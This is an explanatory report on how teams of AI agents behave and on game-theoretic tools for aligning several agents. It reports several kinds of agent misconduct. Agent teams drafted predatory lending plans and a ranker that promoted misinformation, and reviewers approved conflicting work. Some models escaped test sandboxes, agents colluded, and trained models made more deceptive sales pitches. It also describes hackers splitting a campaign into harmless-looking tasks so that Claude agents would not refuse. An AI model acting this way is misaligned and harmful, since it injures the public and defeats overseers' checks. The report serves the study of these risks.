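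The other program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients have it, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. If a discharge costs 1, treating everyone costs 8 per patient and misses no cases. Perfect diagnosis would cost 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75 per patient. A cheaper policy can therefore be better, but any policy that costs less than 2.75 per patient must miss some cases.

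The researchers scored the programs by running them on new data. For the consultancy, seven AI models from different companies graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics.

### A gap of nearly three points

Given the bank's request, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, with both scales converted to 0–1. The team averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In one example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. The team's proposal used zip codes to find households earning less than $45,000, offered them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and included a plan for documents to show regulators.

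Across the ten requests, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's, almost half of the six-point range. Some of this difference comes from refusals, which score very high on ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The single agent averaged 6.86 when it refused and 5.75 when it complied, which implies that it refused or changed the subject in more than half of its runs.

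The figure of 2.27 probably doesn't compare like with like. If the single agent refused the worst requests most often, leaving out its refusals removes many of its answers to those requests but keeps the team's. The grading instructions also bias the business scores. Graders must judge whether a proposal solves the client's problem instead of switching to an easier or more ethical one, so an agent that proposes an ethical alternative automatically loses business points.

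A language model is also a questionable judge of ethics, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a single agent or a team had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the models' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public, not ethicists.

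### How a limit gets lost

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was a large part of the problem. When a manager split a task, any limit it left out of a subtask tended to be lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue did their parts without considering the ethics. A single agent working alone saw the whole request and nearly always discussed the ethics.

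In one example, a single agent and a team of agents each wrote a program to recommend news articles. The single agent's program lowered an article's rank if it looked like misinformation. Ten of its 50 recommendations were fake, and it attracted 2.7 million views. In its documentation, the team also promised to minimise misinformation, but a different team member wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 44 were fake, and the program attracted 4.1 million views.

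This looks more like a mistake than a decision to trade honesty for views. Sorting by misinformation score would be right for a list of articles to send to fact-checkers. The part of the program that scores articles and the part that ranks them must agree on what a high score means. The ranking should start with the highest scores if they mark trustworthy articles, and with the lowest if they mark untrustworthy ones. Either part can be right or badly wrong depending on the other, so a reviewer has to check both before approving either.

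Teams lose other kinds of information in the same way. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments on teams with different structures. Without shared information, errors built up as much as 17 times faster than with a single agent, and a central coordinator reduced this to about four times. These were ordinary task errors, but an ethical limit is also context that team members have to pass on.

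People can exploit this weakness deliberately. Anderson describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, so the Claude agents doing them did not refuse. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025. In the consultancy, the limit disappeared even though nobody was trying to deceive the agents.

### Objections that did not stop the work

Some agents in the consultancy did object, but other agents with narrower tasks ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. Still others responded to an unethical idea by adding a caveat instead of rejecting it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to their training to be helpful. In the bank's proposal, for example, the agents' ethical concerns became the plan for defending the strategy to regulators.

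When a single agent refuses a request, the work stops, but when one agent in a team of eight refuses, the other seven can continue. Suppose each of the eight would refuse 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The project would stop 99.9 per cent of the time if one refusal were enough to stop it, but only 1.7 per cent of the time if all eight had to refuse. Real copies of a model are not independent, and in the consultancy much depended on the agent that wrote the proposal. Still, the same agents can make a very cautious team or a reckless one, depending on a rule that is not in any of their individual instructions.

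Larger teams may also dilute a minority's judgement. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams tended to average an expert's opinion with everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was, and that this effect grew with team size. An agent that is right about an ethical problem could lose influence in the same way, although the study did not test this.

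Peers can also give an agent a reason to misbehave. This happened to some of the OpenAI agents in the attack on Hugging Face that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined. As Anderson points out, the agents that joined had probably already started looking for ways to cheat, so it is uncertain whether the group made each agent worse.

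Anderson separates two explanations for any such group. Contact with the others may change each agent, or the group may behave badly even though its members have not changed. The consultancy shows signs of both. An agent that adds a caveat to a colleague's bad idea has adapted to the colleague, while one that only projects revenue may behave exactly as it would alone. To tell the two apart, a researcher could give an agent the same subtask with and without its colleagues' messages. If its answer stayed the same, the cause would be how the team divided and combined the work.

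### Why review did not close the gap

The gap appeared even though coders in every software team had to get a colleague's approval. This was a simple form of review, which could in principle let agents catch one another's errors. Shen and colleagues did not test remedies separately, and they leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work.

Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run of the news task, a coder came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. The researchers suggest that review may even weaken an agent's own scrutiny, because each agent can assume that ethics is someone else's job, an effect psychologists call diffusion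 of responsibility.

If the manager leaves the misinformation limit out of a subtask, even a careful reviewer who compares the code with that subtask will find nothing wrong. Reviewers need the requirement for the finished program as well as the subtask description. Review may still have reduced the gap, but the experiment had no teams without review for comparison.

Reorganising the team had little effect. The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups, hub-and-spoke teams or random networks. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered the scores for both ethics and business value. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding even a few of these agents to a team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value. For every mixed team, some team with uniform prompts did at least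 as well on both scores and better on one.

These results seem compatible with the credit experiment by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, even though speaking order mattered a great deal there. The agents in that experiment had different priorities, whereas the consultants all had the same goal, and moving them around did not change it.

Giving someone responsibility for the team's work as a whole may work better than peer approval or a new hierarchy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, a safety lead and a shared document restored alignment, and both keep the overall limit visible after a manager has divided the work.

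### Four other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which its developer had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
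| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, as did the team's business advantage. In the consultancy, single agents had little room to improve on ethics, so most of the change came from the teams. A few teams still wrote very unethical proposals, mainly for the car plant and election requests.

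In the news task, better training improved the teams but did not shrink the gap between them and single agents. Opus 4.5 scored 0.213 higher than Opus 4.1 on ethics when working alone, and its teams improved by the same amount. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but still lower than a single Opus 4.5 agent.

The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 teams behave worse than single agents under ordinary prompts is weaker than the main text suggests. The main text reports gaps about as large as those for Opus 4.1, but the appendix describes similar business scores for single agents and teams under these prompts. It notes clearly lower ethics scores for teams when the prompts told agents to ignore ethics.

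Neither OpenAI model showed the general pattern. GPT-4.1's ethics scores were about equally low for a single agent and a team, because the single agent also proposed unethical solutions. GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so its teams were frequently less effective than one agent. Since OpenAI did not train these models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them against rules based on OpenAI's published specification. With these rules, they found a significant difference in only two scenarios, the bank's request and the valuation of an acquisition.

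The gap thus seems to appear only when a model behaves well alone and can also work competently in a team. In a later summary with a more cautious title, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues say that not all teams are less ethical than single agents. They also point out that some teams found solutions with a high ethics score and a moderate business score, which a real client might prefer to a refusal.

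### Requests designed to tempt

The ten requests come from cases in which companies made money by breaking the law, and some almost ask for misconduct. The software tasks set targets that no program could fully meet at the same time. Such tests are a sensible way to find out what agents sacrifice under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how often teams of agents cause harm in ordinary work, where there are usually plenty of good ways to meet a client's goals within the law.

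The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and single agents have since improved in other tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. In most scenarios, an agent could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

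Better single agents could make better teams, as Opus 4.5 did in the consultancy, or leave the gap between teams and single agents unchanged, as in the news task. Few tests would show which happens. In August 2026 Anderson noted that developers' safety reports contained almost no evaluations of several agents together. The exceptions were some basic capability tests for Opus 5 and the vending-machine simulation in which Claude models had formed cartels.

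Training has also changed since the study. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach goals together. Agents trained this way might relay limits more reliably than the consultants did, but they might also defer more readily to another agent with a bad idea.

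### A thousand agents and one proof checker

Agents can divide work without losing the requirement. In November 2026, Anthropic had 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how one lead agent distributed the work among 999 helpers through a shared database. For the hardest part, the helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished the whole proof in 28.7 hours.

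An agent deep in that tree didn't need to understand the whole argument. Each result counted only after Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted it. Correct proofs of the parts combine into a correct proof of the theorem because every subtask specifies exactly what its result must establish and what it may assume.

The agents still needed to know how the parts fitted together. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the first attempts in an earlier project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed because agents lost track of their progress and duplicated work. A shared map showing which statements depended on which others solved this problem. Anthropic also had a program confirm that the statement its agents had proved was Fermat's Last Theorem, since even a correct proof of a slightly different statement would have been useless.

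The news task could have had a similar check. The team had articles labeled as real or fake, so it could have run the finished program on some of them and counted the fakes among the top 50. The limit was two, so a count of 44 would have exposed the reversed ranking, whoever had written it. This test is a relational specification because it applies to the joint product, but it needs no agreement between rivals because one client owns the program and can insist on the test.

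No program can give such a verdict on the bank's proposal. Someone has to read the whole document and decide whether the bank should carry it out. The communication director could have done that, and refusing to write the proposal would have prevented the harm without any change to its colleagues. The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which suggests that training each agent better can close much of it in such cases. The reversed ranking is different because even a well-intentioned agent writing it would have needed to know what its colleague's scores meant.

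## Choosing an objective when others are choosing theirs

The best objective to give an agent can depend on the objectives that other principals give their agents. In delegation games like the one with two self-driving cars, each agent's objective is fixed. A principal who can choose their agent's objective may gain by giving the agent a goal that differs from their own.

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each has an agent that decides how much to produce, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus the total output. If both agents maximise true profit, each produces 4 units. The price is then 4 above cost, and each owner earns 16.

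Suppose firm 1's owner tells its agent to treat the unit cost as 2.4 lower than it really is. Extra units look more profitable to this agent, so it produces more. Firm 2's agent knows this, expects a lower price and cuts its own output. The firms produce 5.6 and 3.2 units, and the price is 3.2 above the real unit cost. Firm 1's owner earns 17.92, more than with an agent that pursued the owner's real goal. The table shows what the owners earn for each pair of instructions, with firm 1's owner first.

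| | Firm 2's agent uses the true cost | Firm 2's agent treats the cost as 2.4 lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's agent uses the true cost** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1's agent treats the cost as 2.4 lower** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Each owner earns more by distorting their agent's view of costs, whatever the other owner does. Both therefore distort it, and each earns 11.52 instead of 16. The choice of objectives is itself a prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent carries out its instructions perfectly.

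This time the buyers benefit, because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 units and the price falls by 1.6. They gain about 14, while the owners, who are the principals here, together lose about 9, so society gains overall.

### Managers with the wrong goal

Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers published an early model in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed owners who pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If the unit cost in the example is 12, a manager whose pay depends 80 per cent on profit and 20 per cent on revenue acts as if the cost were 9.6. If both firms use this mixture, neither owner can gain by switching to another.

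The distortion works only if the rival's manager knows about it. If firm 2's agent still expected 4 units from firm 1 and produced 4 itself, firm 1's distorted agent would produce 5.2 and its owner would earn 14.56, less than the original 16. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings, and that each owner wants its own manager's incentives to be known. The owner of an AI agent could publish its prompt, but a rival would have to trust that the agent runs on that prompt.

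When firms choose prices instead of quantities, the distortion goes the other way. Each owner wants its manager to keep prices high, because the rival will then charge more too. In the umbrella shop example, each owner does best by making its agent treat costs as about 0.55 higher than they are. Prices rise from 6 to about 6.36, and each shop's daily profit rises from 32 to about 33.3. Collusion also raises prices, but here the agents need no agreement or threat of a price war.

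In the quantity game, as in the booking game, either owner could write the better objective, "maximise true profit". But if the other owner doesn't use it, an owner who does earns 10.24 instead of 11.52.

### Models trained to win over an audience

Competition can also favour objectives that make agents less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

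The simpler of two training methods trained the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

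| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
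| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent of Qwen's messages and from 23 to 25 per cent of Llama's. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also rose but stayed below 2 per cent. These increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

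The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. The largest, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. Some changes were tiny, such as the rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches from about 9 to 13 in 1,024.

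El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gains in persuasion seem more robust. When people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they chose the trained model's 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the simulated result.

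The experiment shows that training an agent to win approval can make it less truthful as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about competition between principals, because neither model faced a rival that was adapting to it, and nobody chose an objective in response to anyone else's. A monopolist that trained its model to please customers might get the same result.

Deception also seems to have contributed little to the extra sales. Only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's pitches contained a misrepresentation that the check detected, so most of its 5.9-point gain must have come from other pitches. A seller might therefore keep most of the advantage without making false claims. A rule against claims that the product description doesn't support can be written for a single agent, and an inspector can check it without looking at competitors. But if honest pitches lost many sales, sellers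 would have a reason to drop the rule unless their rivals kept it too.

### Programs that read each other

An owner in the quantity game might be willing to use the true cost only if the other owner does the same. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how to write such a condition into an agent's instructions. Each principal submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's text before it acts.

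In the booking game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, both principals could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold one table. Otherwise, hold several." Both agents then hold one table, and each principal gets 3 points. If B's principal submits anything else, A's agent holds several tables and B's principal gets at most 2. Neither principal can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which principals choose programs. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. It works even if the agents meet only once, unlike the cars' arrangement to take turns.

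The same method works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any attainable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked against it. Some of these outcomes harm third parties. In the quantity game, the owners could use matching programs to each produce only 3 units and earn 18, leaving buyers worse off than under ordinary competition.

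"Always hold several tables" is still an equilibrium, because neither principal gains by being the only one to submit the conditional program. The principals therefore have to settle on a program, and the conditional program works only if both submit exactly the same text. One extra space in either copy would make both agents hold several tables.

Later programs are less fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same in return. With a small probability, it cooperates without simulating anything, which prevents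 two such programs from simulating each other forever.

These methods suit short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of the outcome of every pairing among eight such programs. No comparable proof is available for a language model with billions of parameters, but language models can write short programs or read one another's plans. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code. Some of the programs were cooperative and others deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, which is more practical but lacks the certainty of a proof.

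### Less costly conflict

Conditional programs are harder to use when the principals disagree about what would happen without the programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. If both countries have armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

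| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. They could agree that both will refrain, but a country that expects to win the desert without a fight would be giving up 2 points for 1. If each expects the other to back down, they will not agree to compromise.

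The countries could also send representatives without armies. The payoffs would be the same, except that if both representatives made demands, there would be no war and each country would get 1. But an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5, so both normally arm.

In the solution, each country tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each country gets what it would have got before.

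Neither country has to know how likely war was. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war was more likely, they gain more. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* because it makes no principal worse off, however the representatives would have played.

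The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

The first assumption becomes doubtful if the representatives meet repeatedly or can make further commitments. The second fails if labels matter, as they do when people choose a famous landmark as a meeting place. The second is also uncertain for language models, since GPT-4o chose very differently on the road network with a bridge when only the presentation of earlier rounds changed.

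Players can improve more outcomes when they have more ways to commit. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider a game in which two players each dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 normally never concedes.

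The players agree to treat "dare" and "swerve" only as symbols, and to carry out a prearranged result for each pair. If player 1 chooses "dare" and player 2 chooses "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives player 2 3 of its 8 points, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The other results also move each player's payoff halfway towards 5. Two "dare" symbols still lead to a loss, −2 each, because a harmless clash would encourage both players to dare. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger.

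### Threats to burn money

A principal can sometimes make a similar change alone by giving an agent a *surrogate goal*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

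Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent would have given in to 60 per cent of her original threats, it gives in to 60 per cent of the new ones, so she loses nothing by switching. In the other 40 per cent of cases she may burn $100, but Bob's business suffers no harm. To give her a reason to switch, Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

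A surrogate goal is an objective for one agent, but it protects Bob only if Alice knows about it and believes it. If she suspects that the agent doesn't really care about burned money, she will go back to threatening advertisements.

### Can the other side check, agree and resist cheating?

All these arrangements are hard to verify. In the desert example, each country can see whether the other has raised an army, but not whether its representative treats an unarmed clash as a disaster. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) addresses this problem by studying promises whose breach the other side can detect by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain options. The parties then have less to inspect in advance, but they can't detect a breach of a promise about an agent's private values in the same way.

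The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose the unarmed representatives could make another kind of demand, and Aliceland would get the desert peacefully if both made it. Aliceland would prefer an agreement that used this option, while Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever improvement the other proposes, since either is better than risking war. But if both countries are equally willing to accept the other's proposal, they still need a rule for choosing an improvement.

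*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

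Each principal can submit a program that first predicts the result of both sides' usual strategies. If that result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow the usual strategies. Here the programs could replace a failed meeting with slot 3, so each principal gets 1, as much as if it had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each is willing to accept at least this minimum. They also show that players may get no more than the minimum, even when a better compromise exists.

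A principal might also try to cheat. If Aliceland's representative knew that an unarmed clash was really worth 1, it would always demand the desert. Bobbesia can guard against this by instructing its representative to arm and demand the desert if Aliceland's instructions differ from the agreed ones. Aliceland would then get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can make any safe Pareto improvement a program equilibrium, provided each player's default payoff is at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

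Aliceland could follow the agreed wording and still choose a more aggressive representative, because the agreement makes a clash less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an agent should accept an improvement only if the other side demands no more than it would have demanded without the agreement. To check this, the agent has to know how the other side would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

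The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that programs can read each other's code and that players do not expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since identified a flaw in one of the paper's programs. The program offers a fallback outcome whatever the other side does, which invites exploitation. The organisation is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem, because the other side might need to verify only that the agent's goal has changed. An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so a developer that waits too long could lose the option.

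### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers measured how closely a model's response to the surrogate threat matched its usual response to the ordinary threat.

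A prompt that explained the surrogate goal did much worse than the other methods. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to a new copy of the conversation that contains only the rewritten threat and doesn't mention surrogate goals. The model therefore makes its final decision without being told that the original threat would do its principal no harm.

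The researchers also checked whether an agent that cares about burned money would waste effort on preventing it when nobody has made a threat. With the three-step method, responses to such situations changed by only about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuned models. With the simple prompt, they changed by more than 10 per cent when models answered without reasoning first. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

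These models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old by late 2026 standards. Some almost never gave in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions. Newer models may follow a surrogate goal more reliably, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

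The experiment shows that an agent can respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. It did not test whether a real opponent would believe this and make the harmless threat instead, because it had no opponent that chose which threat to make.

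## Rules written for the group rather than for each agent

With conditional programs and surrogate goals, each principal still writes an objective for its own agent. The alternative is to write one rule for all the agents and enforce it. This can be done with a constraint that makes bad combinations of actions impossible, a contract in which the agents agree to pay one another depending on what they do, or an institution that monitors the agents and penalises those that break its rules.

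In the example of the lake with 100 tons of fish, a limit of 10 tons for each of five agents preserves the stock but rules out some safe ways to divide the catch. If the agents instead report each catch to a program that closes the lake when the month's total reaches 50 tons, they can divide the catch in any safe way but cannot exceed the safe total. The program still works if a sixth agent arrives. However, it lets the fastest agents take most of the catch.

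The idea is older than language models. According to *Institutional AI*, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" in 1995, constraints that a designer imposes to remove bad equilibria while leaving agents free in other respects. But a constraint works only if the designer controls the channel through which the agents act. The program can protect the lake only if there is no other way to fish. Stopping two umbrella shops from both charging 8 is much harder.

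### Contracts that agents sign

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that transfer reward between learning agents. One agent proposes payments that depend on the situation and on everyone's actions. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They can still choose any action, but the payments are automatic, so nobody can break the contract.

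In the booking game, for example, the contract could require an agent that holds several tables to give the other agent 2 points. If both hold several, the transfers cancel out.

| | B holds one | B holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds one** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A holds several** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Holding one table now brings 3 points and holding several brings 2, whatever the other agent does. Both agents should accept the contract, because without it they would each get 2. Any payment above 1 point would work, but the agents have to commit to it before they act. In an earlier method called gifting, agents could give away some of their reward but could not commit to doing so, and such non-binding gifts cannot change a game's equilibria.

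Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind can eliminate welfare regret. If the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* (one where no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out) produces the highest possible total reward.

In the route game without a contract, both cars take route A and get 3 each. Car 1 can propose a contract in which it takes A and gives car 2 1 point to take B, with a large penalty for a car that does anything else. Car 2 then gets 2 + 1 = 3, as much as before, and car 1 gets 6 − 1 = 5. The proposer keeps everything beyond what the other agents need to accept, so it does best by making the total as large as possible. The average rises from 3 to 4, but car 1's passenger receives the entire gain. A designer could limit the transfers to make the result fairer, but this might reduce the total reward.

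The theorem holds only under strong conditions. All agents must observe the full state of the game, the payments must be large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating, and the contract must identify the agent that deviated. Only one agent may propose contracts. If several can, one may use its contract to improve its bargaining position before another makes an offer, and the agents' total reward can fall short of the maximum.

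Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Selfish agents leave the river dirty. Under the contract, the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it clears. In another game, an ambulance can pay the cars ahead of it to let it pass. An agreement to give way without payment would fail, because the cars would lose time and gain nothing.

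Standard training with contracts worked well in simple games but poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore had the agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts, then learn which to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method nearly always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game with so much space that the agents hardly competed, and there selfish agents without contracts did best.

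The researchers decided what the payment was for, and the agents chose only its size. In the harvesting game, an agent had to pay for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples within a distance of 5. So the researchers, who understood the whole game, had already written most of the relational specification.

### A ban compared with an institution

An institution does not need the agents' consent to deter collusion. It deters collusion if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty. Each umbrella shop gains 4 a day by colluding. If a day of collusion has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty must cost at least 40, which is more than the 36 a colluding shop earns in a day. If the chance is 50 per cent, a penalty of 8 is enough.

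*Institutional AI* contains the most direct comparison of a written ban with an institution. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who also ran the energy-reserve study, had two language-model agents manage competing firms. In every round, each firm chose how much of two products to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total output. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

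In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product, each earns the most by producing 60 units. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 per round. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* had already reported that language models learned to divide a market like this.

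The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, the prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- With a ban, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that the firms might be monitored.
- With an institution, a program checked the public record of outputs for signs of coordination. It could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it. Every round, each agent received a notice with both firms' current status and advice on how to recover from a penalty.

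The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was paired with a copy of itself and with each of the other two, making six pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set.

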